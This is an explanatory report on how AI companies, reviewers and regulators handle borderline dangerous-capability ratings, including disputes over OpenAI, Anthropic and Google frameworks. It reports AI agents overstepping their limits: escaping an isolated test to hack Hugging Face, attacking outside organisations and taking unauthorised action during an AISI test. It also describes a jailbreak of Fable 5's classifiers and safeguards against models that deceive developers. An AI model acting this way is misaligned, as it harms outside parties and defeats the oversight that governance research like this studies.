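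Outside testing can cause harm. AISI tests under "deliberately permissive conditions", with open internet access and some safety filters off, to bring out a model's full ability. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a cyber test in July 2026 in which agents took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. AISI has since changed its security arrangements. Stricter isolation, like Irregular's, makes such an incident less likely but may lead testers to underestimate the model's ability.

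### When companies must ask outsiders

Anthropic has the clearest requirement for outside review, but it applies in few cases. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, explains that the original rule requires an independent third party to review a Risk Report if it covers a "highly capable" model and Anthropic considers the public version "significantly redacted". GovAI calls the capability condition "a very high bar".

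In version 3.4, Anthropic links "highly capable" to its threshold for automated research. It judged that Mythos Preview had not reached that threshold. For models that do, the company plans a review by at least one outside party that is "expert, experienced, credible, candid and disinterested".

This makes the requirement least useful for borderline results. Anthropic decides whether a model has reached the threshold, and if it decides the model hasn't, it doesn't have to let an outsider check. The February review concerned this kind of judgement, but METR did it as part of a pilot.

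Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to request a review even when the policy doesn't require one. Anthropic also gave the trust power to approve the choice of reviewer. These powers could close the gap, but thezvi points out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the trust had not requested a review of the August Risk Report, and argues that it should request one next time at the latest.

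OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group may seek independent opinions, and Google may consult outside experts when a model reaches an alert threshold. Neither company's framework makes outside review a general condition of release.

None of the three companies appears to let an outside reviewer veto a release. OpenAI says its leadership made the final decision that the safeguards for Astra were sufficient. Anthropic's closest thing to a binding check comes from its own oversight bodies. According to GovAI, the board and the trust must approve a Risk Report if the company justifies going ahead partly by arguing that its model adds little to the risk from other developers.

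The case against a veto is reasonable. METR lacked the expertise to assess every field covered by the conclusion it reviewed, and a veto would give a small organisation a decision with very large consequences. But a company could give reviewers more influence without a veto by committing to wait for the review and publish a reply to each significant issue before release.

### The auditing proposal

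*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) proposes a more demanding system. Independent auditors would use confidential information to verify companies' safety claims and check their practices against regulations, industry standards and the companies' own policies.

The proposal defines four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much confidence an audit can provide. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1, which they consider the best of current practice, as a starting point for all frontier AI. They want the most advanced companies to reach level 2 soon. At that level, auditors would see more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements, and examine the company as a whole. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. At level 4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company.

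METR's February review already had some of the features they recommend, but fell short on others:

| | METR's February review | Auditing proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Non-public documents, written answers, summaries of follow-up conversations | May also include model internals, governance records and staff interviews |
| Timing | After release | Regular audits, plus reviews after new releases or serious incidents |
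| Company's influence | Saw drafts and could veto publication | Can correct factual errors, without undue influence on conclusions |
| Limits of the finding | Covers Opus 4.6 and less capable models | Lapses when its main assumptions no longer hold |

METR had only Anthropic's account of what one respondent to the staff survey had meant. An auditor able to interview staff could have asked that person directly.

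Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to disclose financial ties, wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs, and work under standard terms so that companies can't shop around for a lenient reviewer. A separate body would supervise the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation. Several co-authors work at METR and Apollo Research, which could gain work from such a system but would also be restricted by its rules.

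The speed of outside review is a practical difficulty. METR took nine weeks to review one section of one report, while OpenAI released Astra two days after rating it Critical. The proposal would help because auditors could examine a company's governance and safety culture, which change slowly, in periodic deep assessments, and use automated monitoring to follow the faster changes to its systems. When a new model arrived, they would have only the new evidence to review.

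## Borderline results before regulators

An outside reviewer can tell a company that its evidence is inadequate, but can't make it hold back a model the way some governments can. In 2026, the European Union, California and the US federal government each had some power over how a company handled an uncertain result, but their rules were very different.

| | Who sets the threshold? | Who has to prove what? | What does an uncertain result trigger? | How can a company contest a decision? |
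|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | The company, supervised by the European Commission | The company justifies that the risk is acceptable | A safety margin of no fixed size | Reply to the Commission, then go to the EU courts |
| California's SB 53 | The company | The state shows that the company broke the law, for example by departing from its own framework | Whatever the framework promises | Defend itself in court |
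| US voluntary framework | Federal agencies, in secret | Not public | Not public | Not public |
| US export controls, as used in June 2026 | No published capability threshold | The company applies for a licence | An immediate ban on unlicensed access | Negotiate or sue |

### The EU's safety margin

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. This compute threshold is easy to apply, but crossing it only requires the developer to assess and reduce the model's risks. Developers set the capability thresholds themselves.

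A developer can show that it meets these duties by following the EU's Code of Practice. Under the Code's safety and security chapter, the developer defines its own levels of risk, explains which risks it would accept, and goes ahead with a model only if it can justify accepting the risks. This puts the burden of proof on the developer, as version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy did.

The chapter also requires the developer to keep a safety margin that allows for tests that missed some of the model's ability, improvements after the assessment, and safeguards that fail. This margin covers much more than a guard band does, but the Code doesn't specify how wide it should be. OpenAI doesn't either in its Frontier Governance Framework, the public summary of how it applies the Code, which promises only "appropriate safety margins".

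The same document shows how a company's thresholds can miss harms that the law covers. In it, OpenAI counts a risk as severe if a model could materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. In OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, severe harm starts at thousands of deaths or injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars. Yet the new document's top two cyber tiers repeat the framework's definitions of High and Critical almost word for word. A model just short of High could still help someone carry out a $1 billion attack, so a result below High doesn't rule out a legally severe risk. OpenAI also estimates the probability and severity of harm, which might catch such a model, but it gives no cut-off for those estimates.

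The Code also generally requires tests by independent outside evaluators. A developer can skip them if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if it searched early for qualified evaluators and found none. OpenAI's summary says only that the company "may" seek outside input, although the full version that goes to regulators could contain a firmer commitment.

If OpenAI has reasonable grounds to think that its case for accepting a model's risks no longer holds, it will reassess those risks and update its report on the model. For its most capable models, it will also consider every six months whether to update the report, unless it plans to release a more capable model within a month. That exception could again leave a provisional rating unsettled because a newer model arrives first.

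### Whether the Commission can act before release

The Commission's AI Office has had enforcement powers since 2 August 2026. It can open investigations and fine a company up to 3% of its annual turnover, and the company can challenge the fine in the EU's Court of Justice.

The first cases may involve OpenAI and Anthropic, but the Commission had not opened formal investigations by 6 December. In *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, Stanciuc (2026) quotes a spokesperson who said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. Bloomberg's sources expected proceedings to open in December or January.

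These inquiries concern break-ins rather than disputed ratings. OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face during a test, and Anthropic's Claude had attacked three organisations. According to Bloomberg's sources, the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. However, Constantin (2026) reported in October, in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, that the AI Act exempts research and that lawyers quickly disputed whether the Act covers the incidents.

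The answer matters for borderline results because a company usually knows least about a model before release. OpenAI spent 25 days deciding whether Astra was Critical, before customers could use the model. If the exemption covers such a period, the Commission could question the final rating but probably not how OpenAI protected the model while deciding. That would be a serious gap, because the Hugging Face break-in harmed an outside company even though the model was unreleased.

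### California turns company policy into law

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, or SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish and follow a framework that includes how they define and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk. The state doesn't set a capability threshold or approve the ones companies set. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, takes a similar approach.

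Under SB 53, whether a company broke the law can depend on an unclear phrase in its framework, so the complaint over GPT-5.3-Codex matters beyond that one model. The state has to prove only that the company failed to do what it had promised, not that a model was dangerous. Only the attorney general can seek a penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation. A critic can file a complaint but can't sue the company under these provisions.

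This gives companies a reason to write vaguely. A company could easily violate a guard band of eight percentage points, and the violation would be easy to detect. The Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI named as its framework under the California law, bases determinations on "holistic judgment" and mentions OpenAI's cautious treatment of unproven models only as an example. A prosecutor would struggle to show that OpenAI had broken either commitment.

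The Preparedness Framework contains firmer promises, such as the duty to halt development of a Critical model. But OpenAI describes that framework as including practices that "go beyond current legal requirements". If a court agreed that only the newer document counts under SB 53, the argument that OpenAI should have halted work on Astra would be much weaker in California. The court might disagree, because the newer document relies on the Preparedness Framework for deployment decisions.

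SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and about whether a company is following its framework. This could be the law's most useful provision for ambiguous results, because a company that announced it had ruled out a capability when its tests were inconclusive could face a penalty even if its framework were vague. The law excuses statements that a company made in good faith and that were reasonable at the time, so an honest error of judgement would probably not be penalised.

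A company can change an awkward rule in its own framework, but it must disclose the change. OpenAI commits to publishing material changes to its governance framework, with its reasons, within 30 days.

### A classified threshold in Washington

The US federal government has set its own threshold, but it isn't public. On 2 June 2026, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave several agencies 60 days to create a classified process for testing models' cyber abilities. The agencies also had to decide at what level a model becomes a "covered frontier model". Defense One (2026) reported that the National Security Agency then determines which models qualify.

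The order also called for a voluntary framework for developers. The administration reportedly finished it in early August but didn't publish it. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted that it was still unclear which models the framework covered and who had access to it.

Secrecy's one real advantage is that it makes contamination less likely, because developers can't train a model on test questions they have never seen. But a company that doesn't know the threshold can't tell how close its model is. If it can't see the tests either, it can't check whether weak elicitation produced a low score or a scoring flaw produced a high one. Outsiders can't tell what the agencies do with a borderline result, or whether they treat competing companies alike.

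### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June, a week after the order, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Claude Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity.

Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter forbidding it to give either model to foreign nationals anywhere in the world without a licence. The letter threatened criminal and civil penalties but didn't explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to a Bloomberg report reprinted by News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The ban covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it shut off both models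 for everyone.

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, a private notice that a company needs an export licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that Commerce has regularly sent such letters to companies that export semiconductors to China, but the breadth of this one was unprecedented.

Most of what the public knows about the evidence comes from Anthropic. The company wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published the same day, that the government had given it only "verbal evidence" of a possible jailbreak. By Anthropic's account, the method was essentially to ask Fable 5 to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws.

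Anthropic gave a fuller account on 30 June. According to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and had the model identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability, a detail Anthropic's first statement hadn't mentioned.

### What the Amazon report could show

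The dispute was about whether Fable 5's safeguards kept the public from using the underlying model's ability to find and exploit vulnerabilities. Anthropic did not dispute that this model, Mythos 5, was dangerous, and described it as better at these tasks than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts.

Anthropic argued that the bypass gave users nothing new. It tested several less capable models, and these found the same vulnerabilities, including Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Every model it tried, even Claude Haiku 4.5, could also reproduce the exploit. If Anthropic was right, withdrawing Fable 5 did little to stop attackers from doing what the report described, because they could use another model.

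These results are weaker evidence about what else the bypass could do. Finding a flaw that a weak model can also find doesn't show whether the same prompts would have unlocked Fable 5's full ability. The obvious test would be to try the method on targets that only Mythos 5 could break. Anthropic wrote that the method exposed no "unique Mythos-level cyber capabilities", but its account doesn't describe such a test.

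Anthropic's other argument relies on a safety margin similar to a guard band. It deliberately sets its misuse classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, and it made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. A jailbreak can therefore get past the classifiers without reaching anything dangerous. Anthropic said the Amazon method fell within this margin and objected that recalling models over such findings would "essentially halt all new model deployments".

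The government could reasonably have seen more danger in the same evidence. A method that gets through the outer part of a safeguard may be a first step towards getting through the rest, and the model behind this safeguard was exceptionally capable. A temporary restriction while experts investigated would have followed the same logic as a provisional rating. But OpenAI at least said which definition Astra might meet when it provisionally restricted the model, while Commerce did not publicly name a threshold, a test that would settle the matter, or a deadline.

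On 18 June, four members of the House of Representatives asked for this information in a letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They requested the technical evaluations behind the decision and asked whether Commerce had judged every model by the same standard, what would end the restriction, who would decide, and whether Anthropic had first had a chance to fix the problem. They wanted answers by 26 June, but Commerce does not appear to have published any.

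Without a stated reason, it was also impossible to rule out other motives. The administration was already in a legal fight with Anthropic, which the Department of War had designated a supply chain risk in February. In Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, one critic suspected the order was really meant to hurt the company.

### What ended the restriction

Anthropic worked with the government to train a new classifier, and reported that it blocked the Amazon method in more than 99% of cases. The new classifier also raised more false alarms during ordinary coding. Researchers at CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, examined the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong".

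A 99% block rate is less reassuring if an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting through, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts would be about 63%. Anthropic's monitoring might catch someone who tried that often. The company also wrote that the answers that got through weren't detailed enough to help an attacker. The 99% figure covers only one method, so it doesn't show how well Fable 5 would resist a new one.

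The restriction ended in two steps. On 26 June, Commerce let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to approved organisations. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the letter cited "significant progress" and Anthropic's commitment to work with the government on standards and releases. Lutnick had considered "diversion risks", presumably the risk of the model reaching the wrong users, and found the safeguards appropriate. Mythos 5 was the less protected version, so this first decision probably depended more on who would use it than on Fable 5's new classifier.

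On 30 June, Commerce dropped the licence requirement for both models, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day. Mythos 5 at first returned only for a set of US organisations. Anthropic also promised the government quick warnings about serious jailbreaks, computing power for government tests, and earlier access to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security.

The public record doesn't show which of these changes persuaded Commerce. The department may have accepted the new classifier, concluded that the original evidence was weak, or wanted the promises of cooperation. The next company to receive such a letter would need to know, because its response would depend on the reason.

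Anthropic has since begun working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to draft a way to rate jailbreaks. The draft rates jailbreaks by how much ability they add beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack they help with, how easily someone could turn them into an attack, and how easy they are to find. The Amazon method would score low on the first measure if Anthropic's tests are right. The ratings would give companies and governments common terms for discussing such disputes, but they would still have to agree on the score that justifies withdrawing a model.

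### Contesting an export order

Commerce's legal case was doubtful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the letter applied to all foreign nationals, but the rule it cited concerns military-intelligence uses in specific countries, including Russia and China. Commerce also had to treat access to the model as an export of its technology, although users only send prompts and receive answers, and never see the model's weights or code. Commerce had said in earlier guidance that potential access to a technology doesn't count as releasing it.

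Commerce could reply that users can copy some of a model's abilities by training another model on its answers, a process called distillation. The essay argues that this reply is unconvincing because export rules already exempt a similar case, the machine-readable form of a program, even though someone could laboriously reconstruct the source code from it.

Anthropic complied and negotiated rather than suing. Another company, Legion Legaltech, filed a lawsuit on 23 June, but Commerce lifted the restriction a week later. A company losing customers every day may gain more from a quick settlement than from even a strong legal argument. That gives the government considerable power to restrict a model on weak evidence.

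### The limited release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI showed the government its plans for GPT-5.6 before the launch. On 26 June it released the model only to a small group of trusted partners, as the government had requested, and told officials about the partners' participation. Chief executive Sam Altman wrote that the company had planned an open launch. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved a wider release.

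OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol below Critical, so its framework allowed a general release with the safeguards for a High model. The government has not publicly explained why it wanted a narrower release, or what changed in the 12 days before it agreed to a wider one. The agencies did not have to finish their classified threshold until August, so unless they finished early, officials made their decisions about both GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's models without it.

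In the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Conner calls the result licensing in practice. The June order explicitly disclaimed any "mandatory governmental licensing", but ten days later the government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models. Two weeks after that, OpenAI could still have refused the government's request, at least on paper. No public evidence shows that officials threatened OpenAI, but they had little need to after forcing Anthropic's withdrawal.

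Conner accepts that the government may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model, and that the action against Anthropic may even have been legitimate. Conner proposes that Congress create a temporary power to impose such restrictions, with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts, and possibly a congressional override. Anthropic also wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases through a process set out in law and "grounded in technical facts".

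Such a law could let officials act on an uncertain result without leaving it unresolved. They could restrict a model immediately, but would then have to name the capability that worried them, let the company test the evidence, and justify any extension by a fixed date. They could keep the details of a dangerous exploit classified and still publish the standard they had applied.

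## Ratings disputed after the fact

Most people who challenge a company's rating have no power to change it. Watchdog groups and journalists challenged OpenAI's handling of two models in 2026, and accused Anthropic of dropping an old promise when it released Claude Opus 4 in 2025. The critics mostly agreed with the companies about what the models had done, but disagreed about what the companies' own rules required. No court or regulator has publicly settled any of these disputes.

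### Did a High cyber rating require safeguards against misalignment?

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026 and treated the model as High in cybersecurity because the company could not rule that level out. Within days the Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks AI companies' safety policies, accused OpenAI of violating its own framework and therefore California's SB 53. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), published in Fortune, reports both sides.

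The dispute is about the entry for High cyber capability in version 2 of the framework. For "large-scale internal deployment", the safeguards column requires protection "against misalignment", such as a model deceiving its developers, sabotaging their research or hiding its abilities. The risk column mentions models that get around OpenAI's monitoring "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability".

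The Midas Project argued that a High rating alone required the safeguards. OpenAI replied that it had meant to require them only for a model that also had long-range autonomy, which it believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked. In the system card, OpenAI conceded that its wording "is ambiguous" and promised to clarify it.

The two sides agreed on most of the facts. OpenAI's staff were using the model, and the company monitored their coding sessions only afterwards. OpenAI acknowledged that this monitoring would not be adequate for a Safeguards Report, the document in which it must show that its protections are sufficient. If the framework required safeguards against misalignment, OpenAI almost certainly didn't have them.

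The text of the safeguards column supports the Midas Project's reading. It already limits the requirement to large-scale internal deployment, so OpenAI could easily have added autonomy as a second condition.

OpenAI's reading fits the rule's purpose better. The column lists "risk-specific" safeguards, and elsewhere in the framework OpenAI commits to identifying plausible routes to harm before choosing safeguards against them. If one route requires autonomy and the model has none, that route needs no safeguards. A separate table also links autonomy to misalignment, since its entry on long-range autonomy calls for a misalignment report when a model is High in any tracked area.

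However, another table in the framework lists arguments OpenAI can use to show that a misaligned model would not cause severe harm, and the first is "Lack of Autonomous Capability". This suggests that OpenAI should have made its point about autonomy in a Safeguards Report, with evidence, rather than using it as a reason not to need one. The Midas Project's reading is therefore better, although OpenAI may well have intended the narrower rule. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, also thought the documents were clear. Gallagher, who gives the Midas Project's side of the dispute in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, reports that two other commentators, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, thought so too.

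Even on its own reading, OpenAI had to know whether the model had long-range autonomy. It admitted that it had no robust tests for this and relied on proxies and expert judgement, including its Safety Advisory Group's. The model had failed every challenge in Irregular's test of multi-stage attacks. But government testers at CAISI found that the model was still making progress on difficult cyber tasks after tens of hours, and OpenAI thought the model's results on simulated networks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy".

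OpenAI therefore applied opposite burdens of proof to the two abilities. It treated the model as High in cybersecurity because it couldn't rule that out, but as lacking autonomy because nobody had shown it had any. If OpenAI had been as cautious about autonomy as it was about cybersecurity, it would have needed the safeguards under either reading.

The California Attorney General's office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny an investigation, and the state does not appear to have taken any public action over the model since. OpenAI has not yet published clearer wording. A similar complaint would be harder to make under the Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI now uses for SB 53. Its definition of High is almost the same, but it lists no specific safeguards beside the definition and promises only "appropriate" ones.

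### Did the Hugging Face models reach Critical?

Two OpenAI models took part in the July break-in at Hugging Face: GPT-5.6 Sol, which the company had recently released, and an unreleased research model that carried out most of it. *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has* (Nolan, 2026) quoted several experts who thought the incident met OpenAI's definition of Critical. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, said "a plain reading of it would say yes".

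OpenAI did not dispute the main facts. In its first account, OpenAI (2026) called the break-in "an unprecedented cyber incident" and confirmed that the models had found and used previously unknown flaws. The models worked for days without human direction and gained full control of at least one Hugging Face server. The question is whether this fits the definition, which a model can meet in either of two ways.

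The first is to build working attacks on unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in "many hardened real-world critical systems". Both phrases are hard to apply to a single incident.

"All severity levels" probably means that a model must be able to exploit even the most serious kinds of flaw. Johnston acknowledged that the flaws used against Hugging Face might not qualify, and that OpenAI could insist on something worse, such as a flaw that gives an attacker control of an operating system's core. The framework doesn't specify a severity scale, or whether severity depends on the flaw itself or on how much damage an attacker does with it.

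"Many" is just as unclear. The models got into systems at OpenAI, Hugging Face and one other service, which is too few if "many" means dozens. It is also debatable whether a site that hosts AI models is a "critical" system. The framework's description of the risk mentions military and industrial systems, which suggests a stricter meaning, but it also mentions OpenAI's own infrastructure, which the models did compromise.

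If "many" means a large number of separate systems, one incident could almost never prove that a model is Critical, because an attacker usually stops after reaching its goal. But OpenAI doesn't seem to have required a large number for Astra, since it described only two successes.

The critics' best argument uses the second way, which is carrying out "novel strategies" against "hardened targets" with only a broad goal. This is easier to apply to the incident because it contains neither of the phrases discussed above. The models' goal was to solve a hacking test, and nobody suggested that they attack Hugging Face. The framework also gives attacks that use new zero-days as an example of novel operations.

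OpenAI could answer that Hugging Face was not a "hardened" target, but it had described the test environment the models escaped from as "highly isolated". It could also argue that no single model had the necessary ability, since it wrote that agents had pooled their work and become capable of things "well beyond what any individual agent might achieve alone". But Astra later had copies of itself to assist it in the tests behind its Critical rating, and it would be inconsistent to count teamwork there and exclude it here.

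Barry (2026) argues in *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* that, even before the incident, expert assessments and benchmarks had suggested that frontier models could carry out this kind of attack. That makes the missing safeguards harder to excuse, but it doesn't settle the rating. Either a Critical rating requires something harder than this attack, or OpenAI should have considered that rating before July.

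### The research model's missing rating

OpenAI does not appear to have published a rating for the research model. On 28 July, it promised that after its investigation it would review the matter with the Safety Advisory Group and the Safety and Security Committee "under our Preparedness Framework". A month later, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) named the model "Internal Model 1" and described it as similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, but gave no rating. It mentioned possible Critical abilities only for "Astra-class" models. OpenAI's technical report, published the same day, has chapters on lessons for security and alignment, but none on how to rate the model.

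Astra became OpenAI's first Critical model on 1 September, which implied that Internal Model 1 had not received that rating. It didn't show whether the Safety Advisory Group had considered Internal Model 1 and cleared it, or had never made a decision.

It is unclear whether the framework required a decision. OpenAI has to assess models before deployment, and it never intended to release this one. But the framework also covers agents used only inside the company if they substantially advance the frontier, and the Safety Advisory Group decides doubtful cases.

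OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident, so a rating would have changed little about how the company handled it after that. The rating would still matter for judging what OpenAI did earlier. If the model was already Critical when OpenAI was training it in May and June, the company had developed it without the safeguards that its framework requires even for unreleased models.

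Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that a different internal model, from the same family as Astra, had also gained administrator access to an OpenAI system in a separate test. OpenAI has described the Hugging Face incident and Astra's rating as separate developments, so it is unclear whether this result contributed to the rating.

The incident also revived the February dispute. Johnston argued that the model that attacked Hugging Face "clearly has long-range autonomy", so the safeguards against misalignment should have applied even on OpenAI's reading. This argument is strong when applied to GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI already treated as High, if Sol's part in the attack showed enough autonomy. For Internal Model 1, the argument depends on the model's rating, which OpenAI hasn't published.

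OpenAI could still argue that a test run is not "large-scale internal deployment", but that reading would exclude the kind of work in which the harm occurred. In August, OpenAI estimated that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face.

### Claude Opus 4 and the promise to define ASL-4

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections in May 2025, Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* accused the company of abandoning the promise in its first policy, from September 2023, "to define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3". The promise was meant to ensure that Anthropic worked out how to recognise the next level of danger before it needed to.

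Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was "outdated". In October 2024, it had redefined the safety levels as sets of protections instead of categories of risk, and had dropped its requirement to define future sets in advance. It later added that its current policy did contain capability thresholds for ASL-4. Obsolete answered that the original promise had also covered "warning sign evaluations", tests that would show when a model was nearing those thresholds, and that the current policy didn't include these in the promised detail.

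Anthropic's reply answers part of the criticism. The company had defined the CBRN-4 threshold and tested Opus 4 against it, so it had some basis for ruling out the need for ASL-4. But a threshold determines only when a model needs stronger protection. If a model reaches it before the company has specified that protection, the company may have to design the protection under pressure.

A commenter on a copy of Obsolete's article raised another possible defence. Anthropic had treated Opus 4 as an ASL-3 model without determining that it had passed the threshold, so perhaps the company had not yet "reached" ASL-3 and the promise wasn't due.

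This defence is plausible under the 2023 definition, because ASL-3 then described how dangerous a model was, and Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 was that dangerous. It is weaker under the 2024 definition. If ASL-3 is a set of protections, Anthropic reached it on the day it put them in place. In the replies that Obsolete published, Anthropic didn't use this defence and relied instead on having replaced the promise.

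A model treated as having reached a threshold should get the same protections as one that has reached it. Anthropic's rule-out convention worked this way, and OpenAI wrote that treating GPT-5.3-Codex as High meant "activating the associated safeguards".

The difference matters for other duties, such as defining the next level. If such a duty starts only when a model has "reached" a threshold, a company can delay it indefinitely by leaving the rating provisional. Anthropic never publicly settled the rating of Opus 4. A framework could prevent this delay by starting every duty tied to a threshold as soon as the company gives a provisional rating.

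Anthropic says it broke no rule that was still in force, because it had replaced the promise seven months before releasing Opus 4. The fairer criticism is that the change was hard to notice. Obsolete found that the main version history did not flag the change, although a marked-up PDF linked from the same page discussed it. Anthropic disputed that it could change its policy at any time, pointing to the board's role in approving changes. But with the board's approval, the company can still remove a promise before it falls due.

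The dispute ended without a ruling, and Anthropic reorganised the whole policy in February 2026. Gallagher quotes Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, as saying it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Karnofsky did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions as a result. But his comment points to a difficulty with strict rules. The more a rating would burden a company, the more reason the company has to resolve a doubtful result the other way.

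### What can reopen a rating

An incident puts more pressure on a company than criticism alone, because it shows what a model did outside the test conditions the company chose. OpenAI refused to directly answer Nolan's question about the Critical rating, but the break-in led it to publish a long technical report and let METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigate the models' behaviour. That investigation concerned alignment, so it did not replace a capability determination.

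New tests can also reopen a rating. OpenAI's framework commits the company to reassess its evaluations as testing methods improve. A major change in how people can use a model, such as releasing its weights, can require a new report as well. But OpenAI decides whether the new evidence or the change is significant enough to require one.

Google faced a similar question in February 2026, according to Gallagher. An updated version of Gemini 3's Deep Think mode scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework called for new evaluations after a "material increase in performance". When the Midas Project asked about new evaluations, Google first replied that the earlier ones still applied, then added that it had done further safety tests, but it disclosed this only in a spokesperson's statement.

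Close reading of a rule works best when the rule is specific, but even a numerical rule can be disputed. Gallagher describes a rule at xAI against deploying any model that lies more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week after publishing the rule, xAI released a coding model that scored 71.9%, arguing that the rule didn't apply to coding models. It later released Grok 4.1 Thinking, which scored 49%, just inside the limit. On a test of 1,000 questions, the 95% confidence interval around that score would run from about 46% to 52%, so the score would not show that the model's true rate of lying was below half.

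### Who can force an answer

| Who | What they can do about a rating at OpenAI | What happened publicly |
|---|---|---|
| Watchdogs and journalists | Ask questions and publish criticism | OpenAI defended its February reading but gave no direct answer about Critical in July |
| Employees | Report a suspected violation, which OpenAI must investigate appropriately | No known result |
| Safety Advisory Group | Ask for more tests or recommend a different rating | OpenAI promised a review after the July incident but appears to have published no result |
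| Board and its safety committee | Demand reports and reverse decisions | The committee oversaw the incident review |
| California Attorney General | Demand evidence and sue | Subpoena in September, lawsuit in November |

Of these disputes, only the one over Hugging Face is known to have led to the use of legal power to obtain evidence. California opened a formal investigation in August and served OpenAI with a subpoena in late September, according to the state Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026).

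On 16 November, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over a hack involving a "rogue" AI agent. The state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and alleges that OpenAI misled the public about how unsafe its products were (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). Bonta blames a lack of safeguards for the break-in (CalMatters, 2026, *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*).

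The lawsuit could reveal whether the Safety Advisory Group ever rated Internal Model 1, and how it interpreted "many". But the court could rule in OpenAI's favour, or find its safeguards inadequate or its public statements misleading, without deciding whether the model was Critical.

If a court had to interpret a framework, it could borrow from contract law, where judges often read an ambiguous term against the party that wrote it. This would favour the Midas Project's reading of the High cyber entry and give companies a reason to write clearly. They might respond by replacing firm commitments with clear but much weaker wording, using terms such as "may" and "appropriate".

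Court cases are also slow, and OpenAI released a more capable model less than two months after the break-in. Gallagher notes that no independent body can resolve a dispute like the one over GPT-5.3-Codex before a model's release. He suggests learning from financial accounting, where a separate organisation writes the standards under a regulator's supervision. Without waiting for such a body, each company could name an outside arbiter in advance, give that person a fixed number of days to interpret disputed wording, and agree to publish the answer and follow it until the company amends its framework.
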